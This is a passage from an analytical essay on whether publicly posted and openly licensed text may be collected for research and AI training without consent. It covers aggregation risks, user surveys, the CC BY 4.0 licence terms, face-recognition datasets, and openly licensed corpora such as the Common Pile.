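Under contextual integrity, therefore, a member who posts to a forum accepts only the uses that fit it, which include some research. The theory is less helpful when members disagree about which uses fit.

### What collecting adds

Collecting posts can reveal who someone is even if, as a team might reply, every post was already public. Suppose the member has posted forty times in six years. One post mentions their town, another their job, another that the sister is a twin, and the latest gives the sister's diagnosis. A stranger who reads one of these posts learns little, but someone who has all forty together may be able to name both the member and the sister.

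Everything in that collection was already public, but finding it used to take effort. A person would have had to know that the member used the forum and then read through years of threads, so in practice the profile did not exist. A searchable archive reduces that work to one query and makes it practical to profile every member at once.

Collections also let researchers infer things that nobody posted. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya cite a 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues, who used the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers to predict race with 95% accuracy, sexual orientation with 88% and political party with 85%. Orrù describes this as a difference between data and the information that someone can extract from it. A person who posts a party photo to show that they were there doesn't mean to publish their facial measurements, though software can compute them from the picture. Likewise,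 a member who writes about not sleeping wants sympathy or advice, and probably doesn't mean to supply evidence for a psychiatric label.

Orrù admits that this distinction is hard to apply. It could cover every inference the writer didn't intend, or only sensitive ones, or only those that need special software. An attentive human reader might also conclude that the member is depressed, and nobody would call that a breach of privacy.

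Collecting posts also takes away some of the writer's power to change their mind. Unlike a speaker in a café, the member can't see who is listening and lower their voice, but they can delete the post. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya suggest that researchers treat deletion as an implied opt-out, but a downloaded copy survives unless the research team checks for deletions and removes it. Model training is even harder to undo. When Meta began training AI on European users' public posts in 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a later objection would keep posts out of future training but could not remove the influence of those already used.

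These are stronger objections to releasing a collection than to studying one, because a team can destroy its own copy but not everyone else's.

### What text authors expect

Whether writers think they have agreed is partly a factual question. For an often-cited survey of Twitter users published in 2018, Fiesler and Proferes recruited people in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 268 who mainly used public accounts. Of these, 61.2% hadn't known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 64.9% said no when asked whether "researchers should be able to use tweets in research without user permission".

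The same people were much less worried about research itself. About half were comfortable with researchers using tweets, and only 20.5% were uncomfortable. If a researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53.4% would agree, 13.8% would refuse and 32.8% said it would depend. Only 21.3% minded if a study analysed their tweet among millions of others, compared with 46.8% if it was among a few dozen. But discomfort rose from 27% for a study using one of their tweets to 48.5% for a study using their entire history, so many users seem to share the worry about aggregation.

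Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak (2023), in *When research is the context*, surveyed 1,212 American users of dating apps, Instagram and Reddit in September 2020. Each person read 35 short scenarios that varied who wanted the data, what they would take, why, and whether they told the user. People then rated their agreement with statements such as "This use of my data is appropriate" from 0 to 100. Consent mattered more than any other factor on all three platforms, but the differences in the average ratings were modest:

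| Users of | Consent beforehand | Told afterwards | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | 69.5 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| Instagram | 60.0 | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| Reddit | 62.2 | 55.1 | 51.2 |

People on average leaned slightly towards calling the use appropriate, even when they would never be told about it. They also tended to agree that the same uses concerned them, with averages from 61.9 on Reddit to 69.9 on Instagram. The scenarios included advertisers and the police as well as academics, so the averages are a poor guide to opinion about university research alone. But they suggest that a yes-or-no question about permission makes people's views look firmer than they are.

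Recent surveys mostly ask about companies that train AI, and they find stronger opposition. In a Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, reported in noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data. MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) adds that 66% actively opposed it. noyb commissioned the survey to challenge Meta's legal case, so the results call for some caution, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The wording of the questions also matters. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares 212 members of the public with 76 AI practitioners, asks whether companies should be able to train on public data "without explicit informed consent" and gives social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples. A person could easily feel differently about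 a government report and their own posts, and a single answer can't show that.

Professional writers are the most united in wanting to be asked. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, surveyed more than 2,400 authors in a follow-up to a poll published in May 2023. It found that 96% thought AI developers should have to get a writer's consent and pay for using the work, while 3% accepted use without either. In the Australian Society of Authors' survey, 98% said that AI companies should ask permission. But writers differ on whether they would give it. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, many of the 13,574 British authors surveyed would accept training on their work if developers asked, paid and gave credit. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its respondents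 would refuse even if paid.

These authors sell their words, and many fear that AI will replace them, so their answers are weak evidence of what someone who posts on a health forum for advice would think. A survey by the publisher MIT Press is more relevant, because some of its books are free to read online. In *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI?*, Brand, Carrera and colleagues (2025) report that over 850 of about 6,000 authors replied. Half were open to licensing their work for training under certain conditions, and only 3% supported use without consent, payment or credit. They disagreed about whether a book that is open for reading is also open for training. If academics who know what open access means can't agree on this, it is hard to infer an answer from the member's decision to post.

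### What contributors did

In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied what photographers did, rather than what they said they wanted, when the website Unsplash offered their work for AI training. Photographers on Unsplash let anyone use their pictures free of charge, even commercially. In August 2020 the site released a dataset describing 25,000 nature photos for uses that included commercial AI. Photographers could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts.

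Many more photos met the criteria than the dataset could hold, and the database query chose among them in no deliberate order. The researchers could therefore compare 8,298 photographers with work in the dataset with 3,754 who had eligible photos but were left out. They subtracted the second group's change in monthly uploads from the first group's and found a relative drop of about 1.1 uploads a month, or 38% of the average of 2.9. Photographers who advertised themselves for hire cut back more than the others. A smaller sample showed no similar drop on Instagram, which suggests that the photographers had not lost interest in photography.

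The comparison is imperfect because photographers with more eligible pictures were more likely to end up in the dataset, and the affected group had been uploading about three times as much as the other. The two groups had followed similar trends for 18 months beforehand, but very active contributors may also be more likely to burn out. Photographs are also only indirect evidence about text, and a photographer who competes with AI has a financial motive that the forum member lacks.

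Even so, these contributors had already given everyone permission to use their pictures, and many still seem to have objected to this use. If members of a health forum reacted the same way, the forum would lose frank posts and its patients would lose advice.

### Do unmet expectations show a wrong?

The surveys are most useful as evidence against the claim that publishing a text means agreeing to its study. People can't agree to a use they have never heard of, and most of the Twitter users hadn't known that researchers used tweets. Twitter's privacy policy did mention that universities might analyse public posts, but few people read such policies, and informed consent requires understanding. People can go years without learning how their posts are used. One complaint collected in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) comes from a user who had just learned that two years of posts had gone into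 training AI models.

It is harder to conclude from this that researchers wrong people by studying them. Politicians might all prefer that nobody analyse their speeches, but they would have no right to insist. A survey in which 90% of users approved would not settle the matter for the other 10% either. Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton (2021), in *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, call people's expectations an important but "not entirely deterministic" signal of what respect for their autonomy requires.

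The German survey counts against the idea that people object only because they are badly informed, and that researchers could solve the problem by announcing what they do. Almost 75% of the Meta users had heard of the company's plans, and still only 7% wanted their data used. These users expected Meta to use their posts only in the sense that they could predict it, and they did not think they had accepted it. Lenhart and Shilton (2025), in *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways?*, study young adults' views of researchers' access to TikTok data, and their title sounds more like resignation than consent. This is awkward for European law, where people's reasonable expectations help decide whether a company may scrape their posts, because a company that announces its scraping widely could change what people predict without persuading them to agree.

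The surveys give researchers a reason to ask for consent when asking is easy. Most of the Twitter users wanted a say, and more than half would have said yes, so a team that wants to quote one user has little to lose by asking. The case for asking is weaker when a study reports only averages from millions of posts, because relatively few people minded that.

### Research on people who would refuse

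The argument from sampling bias still holds, and the surveys are an example of the problem. Hallinan and colleagues point out that people who dislike research tend not to answer questions about it, so the surveys probably understate the opposition. They used news comments partly to hear from such people, and they quoted the comments without asking the commenters. They reasoned that someone who comments on a news article is addressing strangers and wants their view known, and they chose quotations that would be hard to trace through a web search.

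The bias introduced by requiring consent would depend on whether the people who refuse differ from those who agree in the trait being studied. A team that counts spelling mistakes in forum posts would lose little if a third of the members said no. But the most distressed members might be the least likely to reply to a request, so a distress detector trained on everyone else could miss the people who most need help. That risk is a serious reason to look for an alternative to individual consent.

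The argument from platform power has some merit, but companies already control access without any consent rule. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya note that Facebook restricted its data feed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and that LinkedIn sued a company that scraped its site. A legal right of access would help researchers more than declaring that users have consented. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let researchers use publicly accessible data, but only to study systemic risks such as those the platforms' services create.

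The Cambridge Analytica case also shows why it matters who counts as a researcher. The political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' private records through a Cambridge University psychologist who said the data was for research. Any quick ethics check for risky studies should therefore also cover where the data will go.

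## What an open licence permits and what it leaves out

The forum's members posted in public and, when they joined, agreed to release their posts under a Creative Commons licence. According to premise 3 of the argument for skipping consent, such a licence is itself permission, but how much it permits depends on its wording.

The licence in this example is *Attribution 4.0 International* (CC BY 4.0), one of the licences written by the non-profit organisation Creative Commons.

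### The copyright permission

Under section 2(a)(1), the member gives everyone in the world free permission to copy the post, adapt it and share the result. The permission covers all media and formats, "whether now known or hereafter created". The team can therefore translate the thread, cut it into sentences and publish it as a dataset without infringing the member's copyright. Public access to the forum alone would give the team much less permission.

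The permission covers only rights that the member has authority to license. If the post includes a paragraph from a hospital letter, the hospital presumably still holds the copyright in that paragraph. Under Section 5, the member guarantees nothing, not even that they own what they posted.

The team might not need the licence. Copyright law has exceptions, such as fair use in the United States, and under section 2(a)(2) the licence's conditions don't apply where an exception covers the use. Courts disagree on how far these exceptions cover AI training. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists one US ruling that training was fair use, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and another that it was not, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. A team that relies on an exception can hardly cite the licence as the writer's agreement.

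### Privacy

Section 2(b)(1) leaves privacy, publicity and personality rights out of the licence, but the member agrees not to assert any such rights they hold "to the limited extent necessary" for others to use the copyright permission. Creative Commons gives the example of someone who licenses a photograph of themselves and then cannot invoke privacy to stop others sharing it. By the same reasoning, the member probably cannot invoke privacy to stop the team sharing the post.

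It is less clear what else the member has given up. The waiver probably doesn't cover profiling, because nobody needs to combine forty posts and work out who wrote them in order to copy or share one. Whether it covers the distress label is harder to decide. The team could call the labelled post an adaptation, but the member could reply that the label is new information about them, not a new version of their text. The waiver also applies only "to the extent possible", and a copyright licence probably cannot remove the GDPR right to object.

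When someone posts about a sick sister under an open licence, the sister has not waived any of her rights. According to Creative Commons, a licence does not affect third parties' privacy rights, and reusers must get permission from those people for relevant uses. Privacy law determines which uses need permission, but the licence never supplies it. Creative Commons recommends that licensors who know of such rights mark the material to warn reusers, but few people asking a forum for advice about a sick relative would think to do so.

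### No way to take it back

The member can delete the post or stop offering it under the licence, but section 6(c) keeps the licence in force. It lasts as long as the copyright, which in most countries ends decades after the writer's death. If the sister finds the thread and the member deletes the post at her request, anyone who already has the archive may still republish it as far as copyright is concerned. Reusers lose the permission only if they break the terms, and they regain it automatically if they fix the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

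Members who joined as children may be able to cancel the licence on what they wrote. Creative Commons notes that in many parts of the United States, people who reach adulthood can cancel some agreements they made as minors. It doesn't know of anyone who has tried this with one of its licences.

### Crediting writers or hiding them

Section 3(a)(1) requires anyone who shares the post to credit its writer by the name or pseudonym they supplied, link to the original where practicable, and state whether the text was changed. Journalists usually welcome this credit when someone reprints their articles. For the forum thread, however, it means publishing the member's username and a link to the post beside the label "severely distressed". Research ethics guidelines often recommend removing usernames and paraphrasing quotations instead.

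The licence's credit requirement conflicts with anonymity only when the team shares the text. Creative Commons doesn't require credit for use inside an organisation, so a team that keeps the archive to itself and publishes only averages can hide every name. A team that releases the labelled posts has to choose between crediting the writers and keeping them anonymous, unless a copyright exception also covers the release.

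*Creative Commons Biometrics* (Harvey, 2022) describes a similar conflict in face recognition datasets. Crediting a photo can put a real name next to data that identifies a face, which Harvey thinks would break privacy law in Europe or the United States, but omitting the name breaks the licence. The credit names the photographer, who is often not the person pictured, so the problem is worst for self-portraits. Forum posts are like self-portraits because their writers are usually among the people they describe.

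The writer can resolve the conflict by asking a reuser to remove the writer's name, which section 3(a)(3) requires the reuser to do as far as is reasonably practicable. Creative Commons' *What's New in 4.0* explains that version 3.0 gave licensors this right only over adaptations, and version 4.0 extended it to exact copies. A forum could also let members choose, when they join, not to be credited by name.

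However, only the licensor can make this request. A team that wants to hide the names without being asked should, strictly speaking, get the members' permission first, although the licence was supposed to make asking unnecessary. Few members would sue over a missing username, so a team that hides names without permission is probably taking the smaller risk. Even with the names hidden, a web search can still trace the wording, and the sister's diagnosis stays in the dataset.

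### A licence compared with informed consent

| | CC BY 4.0 licence | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it? | The copyright holder | The person whom the research affects |
| What do they know? | The licence terms, if they read them; nothing about any particular study | The purpose, procedure, risks and expected benefits |
| How specific is it? | Anyone may copy, adapt and share the work in any medium | One team may do the things it described |
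| Can they withdraw it? | No, though they can ask reusers to remove their name | Yes, at any time |
| Whom does it cover? | The licensor, for the rights they hold | Only the person who agreed |
| In the forum thread | The member gave it on joining; the sister gave nothing | Neither has given it |

Some of these differences favour the licence. A second team can check the first team's results without finding every member again, and nobody can withdraw posts from a dataset because they dislike a finding. Consent doesn't automatically help the sister either, because the member's informed consent would cover only one of the two people in the post.

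### Labels that mislead

So far the example has assumed that the member wrote the post and agreed to the licence. In practice, the licence label on a text is often wrong. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes one cause, licence laundering, in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under an open licence that they had no right to grant. A person might copy a stranger's lecture, upload it to YouTube and mark it CC BY. People who download it in good faith would then wrongly believe that the lecturer had given permission.

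When Kandpal and colleagues built a large collection of openly licensed text, they left out several well-known sources because they could not be confident that the licence information came from the copyright holders. These included OpenAlex, YouTube Commons and a dataset of posts from the discussion site Hacker News. For video transcripts, they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. A program that searches web pages for Creative Commons notices will also keep a page where the notice covers only a single photo, so they manually checked the 1,000 largest web domains and kept only those that applied such a licence to everything. They warn that some mislabelled text probably remains in the collection.

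Creative Commons keeps no register of who owns a work. It advises people who find an unauthorised licence on their work to tell whoever applied the licence to remove it, and perhaps to see a lawyer. Following this advice won't retrieve copies that other people have already put into datasets.

A collection licence can mislead even when it is valid, because it covers the collection but not the texts inside it. Dolma and the web collections FineWeb and TxT360 all use one such licence, the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By). If the forum's operators had put ODC-By on the archive and never asked members to license their posts, the team would have had permission to use the compilation but no licence for any of the posts.

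### Photographs for face recognition

The complaint that Creative Commons had become a way to avoid getting consent grew out of photography, where the licensor and the person in the picture are often different people. In 2007 Virgin Mobile used a schoolgirl's picture in an advertisement. The photographer had posted it on the photo-sharing site Flickr under a Creative Commons licence, but the girl had not consented. A US court dismissed her family's lawsuit, *Chang v. Virgin Mobile*, because it lacked jurisdiction over the Australian company, so it never decided what the licence allowed.

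Machine-learning researchers later used millions of such photos. In 2014 a group that included researchers from Yahoo Labs released YFCC100M, a list of links to about 100 million Flickr photos and videos under Creative Commons licences. Harvey reports that its creators called it "free and legal to use", although most of the licences carried conditions. Other researchers used it to build MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset released in 2016. In January 2019 IBM took nearly a million photos from YFCC100M for Diversity in Faces and added descriptions of the subjects' appearance. IBM presented this dataset as a way to reduce bias in face recognition. Price (2019) reports in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that neither the photographers nor their subjects had given express consent.

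Creative Commons responded with *Use and Fair Use* in March 2019, the day after NBC News reported on the dataset. It wrote that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to address research ethics in AI, and that both were matters for public policy. Open Future's *AI Commons* later criticised the statement for shifting responsibility to other organisations while many Flickr users remained unaware of how companies used their photos. That is a reasonable complaint about an influential organisation, but the statement accurately described what Creative Commons licences can do.

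Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, used the statement to criticise dataset builders. They called treating a licence as consent to training the "Creative Commons fallacy". As further support, they noted that MegaFace and Diversity in Faces had both disappeared after investigations. The deletions are weak evidence, since a company may withdraw a dataset simply to end bad publicity, but the argument holds without them because the licence itself excludes the rights of the people pictured. Deletion also protected those people less than it might seem, because, as Harvey notes, copies of several withdrawn face datasets soon appeared elsewhere.

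### Did licensors mean "any purpose"?

New (2019) defended IBM in *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data*, arguing that people had shared the photos under a licence that let others use them for any purpose. HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) also defended IBM, objecting to the word "scraped" on the grounds that the photos were licensed.

This is a good reply to photographers who chose such a licence, because someone who permits every use in every future medium has given up the power to veto the ones they dislike. If licensors could add unstated exceptions later, nobody could rely on an open licence, including the teachers and encyclopedia editors whom most licensors are happy to help. But the reply doesn't apply to the people in the photographs, who didn't license anything.

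It also applies to fewer photographers than New suggests. In Harvey's February 2022 count, about 302 million of the 464 million Flickr items under Creative Commons licences with conditions had a licence that barred commercial use. The proportion in IBM's dataset may have been different, but on Flickr as a whole, most people who chose these licences had not agreed to their work being used for every purpose.

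Anyone who argues that licensors meant the permissions they gave should accept that they also meant the conditions. Researchers have often ignored those conditions. Harvey examined the 59,144 photos of people in COCO, a widely used dataset for teaching programs to recognise objects. Of these, 57,245 had Creative Commons licences, more than 99% of which required credit, but the dataset credited none of the photographers.

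Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, adds a share-alike condition, which requires anyone who shares an adaptation to release it under the same licence. It is unsettled whether a model trained on Wikipedia counts as an adaptation. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what developers had to do. The foundation replied that they must follow both the attribution and share-alike terms and that many AI companies may not be doing so. It also said a general notice to customers would not be enough, because everyone who receives the content must get the notice.

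Bommarito and colleagues left Wikipedia out of their dataset. A developer can easily credit Wikipedia as a whole, but tracing one sentence of a model's output to particular articles is very difficult and perhaps impossible. They admit that the Wikimedia Foundation's interpretation is not final. They also say that developers who ignore the terms would arguably breach a contract even if training is fair use. This is hard to reconcile with Creative Commons' position that nobody has to comply with a licence when a copyright exception already allows the use. Kandpal and colleagues did include Wikipedia, since CC BY-SA meets the usual definition of an open licence.

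Kandpal and colleagues concede that a copyright holder who chose an open licence didn't necessarily have model training in mind, but they point to the licences' standard wording about future media and formats. That wording is a good answer to a copyright complaint but poor evidence of informed consent, because a person can agree to unknown uses without understanding them. Some photographers on Unsplash, for example, had allowed almost any use of their work, yet uploaded less after the site offered it for AI training.

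How a person came to accept the licence also matters. A scientist who compares several licences and picks CC BY for an article has made a decision about reuse, whereas a forum member who had to accept a licence before asking for help may not have read it.

People also can't easily show that they object by choosing a stricter licence. Hollich, training manager at Creative Commons, advises choosing the most permissive licence that meets one's goals, because restrictive ones can hinder human readers while doing little to prevent AI use. A writer who keeps using CC BY on this advice may therefore still oppose AI training.

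### CC signals

Creative Commons now accepts that its licences don't express what many people want. In September 2026 it asked, in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*, whether the intentions of people who shared work before AI became mainstream still hold. Its main response is CC signals, a project it launched in June 2025 to let people state how they want AI developers to use their work. It first planned the signals as requests that developers could choose to follow.

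Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026) reports that the community found requests without enforcement inadequate because they would not shift power. The organisation considered rewriting its licences and decided against it for two reasons. The licences deliberately control only what copyright controls, and changing that could disrupt how people already use them. The organisation's supporters are also split, with some regarding any attempt to control AI uses beyond copyright as a betrayal of open sharing and others thinking it essential.

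The project has since turned to legally enforceable tools. In July, Creative Commons' *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* announced plans to develop them with a small group of organisations that look after open collections. Creative Commons and other open knowledge groups worked on the first of these tools at a meeting in Chicago on 2–3 November. Creative Commons plans to release an early test version in early 2027, having originally aimed for November 2025.

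An enforceable signal could help the forum's operators insist that developers use the archive only for certain purposes, such as non-commercial research. It might also help the member if the operators asked members what they wanted. But Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025) describes the project as a way for creators and custodians of collections to express their wishes, and the sister is neither a creator nor a custodian.

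## Text collections built only from open licences

While Creative Commons works on its signals, some dataset builders rely on the existing licences and collect only text that they can show to be openly licensed or in the public domain. If an open licence can ever substitute for consent, it should do so in these collections.

### The Pile and its three tests

These collections are partly a response to the Pile, a dataset of more than 800 gigabytes of mostly English text that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. It had 22 components, ranging from medical papers to film subtitles. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, rated each component on three tests:

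1. The text is public if anyone can get it freely and readily online. Text behind a paywall fails, and so does text available only by torrent.
2. It complies with terms of service if the builders obtained and used it as the website's terms allow.
3. It has authorial consent if the writers agreed to the use, or if no reasonable person could have assumed that the text would stay out of research.

They treated unclear cases as a lack of consent. They also warned that following a site's terms doesn't mean the writers have consented, since people rarely read terms of service.

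Every component passed the first test, and about half passed all three. Common Crawl web pages, Hacker News comments and the Enron emails passed only the first two. The US government collected the emails during a criminal investigation of the company, and the employees who wrote them knew about the release but could not refuse it.

Five components failed both of the last two tests, including YouTube captions and Books3, a copy of the books on a private file-sharing site. Books3 made up 12% of the Pile after weighting, and it still counted as public because someone had put the copy online. Gao and colleagues included all five because they reasoned that these datasets, or the tools for making them, were already so widespread that the Pile added little harm. That reasoning would excuse any further copying of a text once an unauthorised copy was widely available.

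Some copyright holders disagreed, and Kandpal and colleagues report that the Pile was subject to takedowns under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Only a copyright holder can use that procedure, so it is not available to a person described in someone else's text, like the sister in the forum thread.

### How the Common Pile chose its text

In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a successor to the Pile, the Common Pile v0.1, with about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They included only text that was in the public domain or under a licence that met the Open Definition, which ruled out Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. They also left out text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a person can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

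Checking the licences took a lot of manual work. For the web portion, a program searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of the web, for pages with a Creative Commons notice. Team members then checked 1,000 domains and found that only 537 applied the licence to all their text. Some software developers write contradictory notices such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable way to automate these checks.

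They included software projects with several licences only if all the licences were open. They also excluded volunteer-run wikis that consisted largely of song lyrics, whatever licence the wiki displayed.

Before training a model, the team removed duplicates, poorly scanned pages and most text in other languages, along with some abusive text and contact details. This reduced the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. Most of the removed data was computer code, which had made up nearly two-thirds of the original.

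### How well the models work

The team trained two language models on this text, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The table compares it with models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text, and with Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model released in April 2025.

| Model | Average of 11 tests | Exam questions (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) |
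|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 54.7 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 1 | 53.4 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 76.2 |
| MPT | 54.3 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 77.6 |
| OpenLLaMA | 54.5 | 40.3 | 27.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 77.0 |

At an equal training budget, then, using only open text did not lower performance on average. A second Comma model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2 and 58.8 for DeepSeek's comparable model. However, the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text.

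A smaller experiment gives a fairer estimate of how much the restriction lowers performance. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, averaged 43.7. The two models scored about the same on science and exam questions, and nearly all of the gap came from tests of common sense.

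The gap to Qwen3 is much larger, but most of it may be because Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens. A team that uses only open text can't simply train on more tokens, because it runs out of new text. Comma's filtered data comes to roughly 460 billion tokens. The first model's trillion training tokens included most sources six times, and the second model's included some of them up to 16 times. Matching Qwen3's token count would take nearly 80 passes through the same text. Looser filtering would help somewhat, and the supply is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

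The shortage is worse in smaller languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on their openly licensed Danish collection and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On Danish news from 2025, a model trained only on the collection scored 23.6. Google's Gemma 3, which had already been trained on far more text, scored 9.7 without the collection and 8.9 after further training on it. A Danish team that wants a useful model will therefore probably start from one like Gemma, whose training data is not public. Further training on open text does not address the consent of the people whose writing was used to train the original model.

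### Whose words these are

The Common Pile's builders checked that each source was open, but often someone other than the writer had made it open. The shares below refer to the text used to train the first Comma model.

| Source | Share | Who or what made it open | Who had little or no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (the largest collection) | 27.4% | Researchers, often under a funder's or journal's rules | Patients and others whom the papers describe |
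| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 13.5% | The company, through one licence for all posts | People whom the posts describe |
| GitHub issues and comments | 6.1% | The owner of each software project | Commenters, and people they mention |
| Court decisions | 1.9% | The law | Litigants, witnesses and victims |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.8% | A public-domain release of the whole archive | Individual participants, and people they mention |
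| US regulatory documents | 0.8% | The law | People and companies named in them |

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is the closest of these to the invented health forum. Contributors accept the licence when they post. Most write about technical subjects, but some sites cover parenting and problems at work, where a question can easily describe a child or a colleague. In July 2024 the company stopped uploading full copies of its sites to the Internet Archive, and users now have to log in to download them. Kandpal and colleagues mostly used copies that volunteers had uploaded that December. The licence allows this, but answers that contributors have deleted since then are still in the dataset.

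On GitHub, where programmers share code, the site's terms apply a project's licence to every comment on it, so someone who reports a fault in a program is writing under a licence that the program's owner chose. The Common Pile also contains each comment as it was first posted, because the data source doesn't record edits. If someone pastes an error report that includes their full name and employer, then removes both a minute later, the dataset still contains them.

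The Ubuntu logs cover discussions since 2004 in chat channels about the Ubuntu operating system, which many people use for technical help. Gao and colleagues rated them as passing on authorial consent. That is generous, given that they said they would treat doubtful cases as refusals. The rating makes more sense under the second half of their test, since regulars in a publicly logged channel could hardly assume that nobody would reuse what they typed. But someone who joined once in 2005 to fix a laptop may not have known about the logs.

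Usually nobody chose a licence for government documents, because US law gives no copyright to what federal employees write as part of their jobs. Regulations.gov also hosts public comments on proposed rules, but Kandpal and colleagues describe taking only the documents that agencies published. The comments would need some other legal basis, because members of the public aren't writing as federal employees.

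The 6.7 million court decisions are the hardest case for anyone who thinks reuse always needs consent. Judges' decisions carry no copyright in the United States, on the principle that people must be able to read the law that binds them. That principle is a good reason to publish a decision even if everyone named in it objects. If the sister sued her hospital, the judgment might describe her illness in more detail than the forum thread does, and she would have little power to keep it private.

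The principle justifies publication better than it justifies every later use. The absence of copyright permits a program that helps people understand the law by finding relevant precedents, but it also permits one that tells landlords which applicants have sued before, which doesn't help people understand the law.

Even when people choose a licence, it may not cover everything they wrote. Researchers who upload a paper to arXiv can pick a restrictive licence for it, but arXiv releases every abstract with all copyright waived. The Common Pile therefore includes the abstracts of papers whose full text it had to leave out.

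### Three other collections

Other builders share the aim but disagree about which licences are acceptable and how much proof they need.

KL3M, the collection by Bommarito and colleagues, has the strictest rule on licences. A text qualifies if it never had copyright, has entered the public domain, or has a licence that imposes no serious burden on a model developer. The licence condition excludes all share-alike text, including Wikipedia. It allows CC BY text only where giving credit is practical, for example where one institution accepts credit for everything. Almost all the remaining text comes from governments.

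Governments published these documents but did not write most of them. About 72% of KL3M's 1.35 trillion tokens come from filings that the law requires companies to make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Bommarito and colleagues say their project builds on "positive legal rights and consent", but a compulsory filing is an odd example of consent. They also include millions of documents from RECAP, an archive of US federal court records, citing, among other grounds, a copyright waiver from the non-profit that runs it. But litigants and their lawyers wrote many of these records, and the non-profit can waive only the rights it holds.

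In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) follow the Common Pile's definition of "open" but require less proof that a text meets it. Their collection contains 155 billion tokens from 41 sources. They generally trust a source's stated licence if the source is an established institution such as a national library or a verified platform. Because open German text is scarce, they accept that some licence labels will be wrong. YouTube Commons, the set of video transcripts that Kandpal and colleagues rejected, supplies more than 9% of the German collection.

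The German Commons also contains nearly a million reader comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Researchers collected and licensed them "in collaboration with the newspaper". The readers may have given the paper the right to license their comments when they signed up, but nothing suggests that anyone asked them about training language models.

The age of the texts in the German collection gives the people in them some protection. Historical newspapers and books dominate the collection, and news and cultural texts together make up 82% of its tokens. One newspaper archive starts in 1671. Most of the people named in such material have died, so they fall outside both the GDPR and the Common Rule, and Gienapp and colleagues say that the historical slant reduces the harm if personal information remains. But a model trained on the collection learns much of its German from old print.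 Gienapp and colleagues call for more contemporary text, which would bring in more living people.

Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens, accepts much the same licences as the Common Pile, but builders of other collections doubt its licence records. Kandpal and colleagues note that it doesn't keep full licence information for every document. Bommarito and colleagues say that even a quick look turned up a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted text. When Gienapp and colleagues applied stricter licensing and quality rules to its German portion, it shrank from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. These critics were all building alternatives, so they had some interest in finding faults, but the fall in the German count is hard to attribute to that interest.

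Enevoldsen and colleagues propose traceable licences as a remedy. Besides labelling *Alice in Wonderland* as public domain, a builder would record that its author died in 1898, so that anyone could check the reasoning. This would expose many false labels. It would also give a text's author something specific to dispute, but the record would still contain nothing about third parties.

### What careful licensing solves

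Using only text with carefully checked open licences resolves most of the copyright objection, because the builders of a collection no longer depend on a court ruling that their copying is fair use. Some text is still mislabelled, and crediting writers is still difficult.

Using only openly licensed text also makes research easier to share and repeat. Enevoldsen and colleagues mention a leading Danish language model that its makers withdrew after legal threats, and a Nordic text collection that was never released, presumably because of copyright. When data disappears, nobody can check the results that depended on it. The secret datasets behind most commercial models also make it impossible for people to find out whether their own words are included. An open collection lets them check, but unfortunately it also lets anyone else search for their words.

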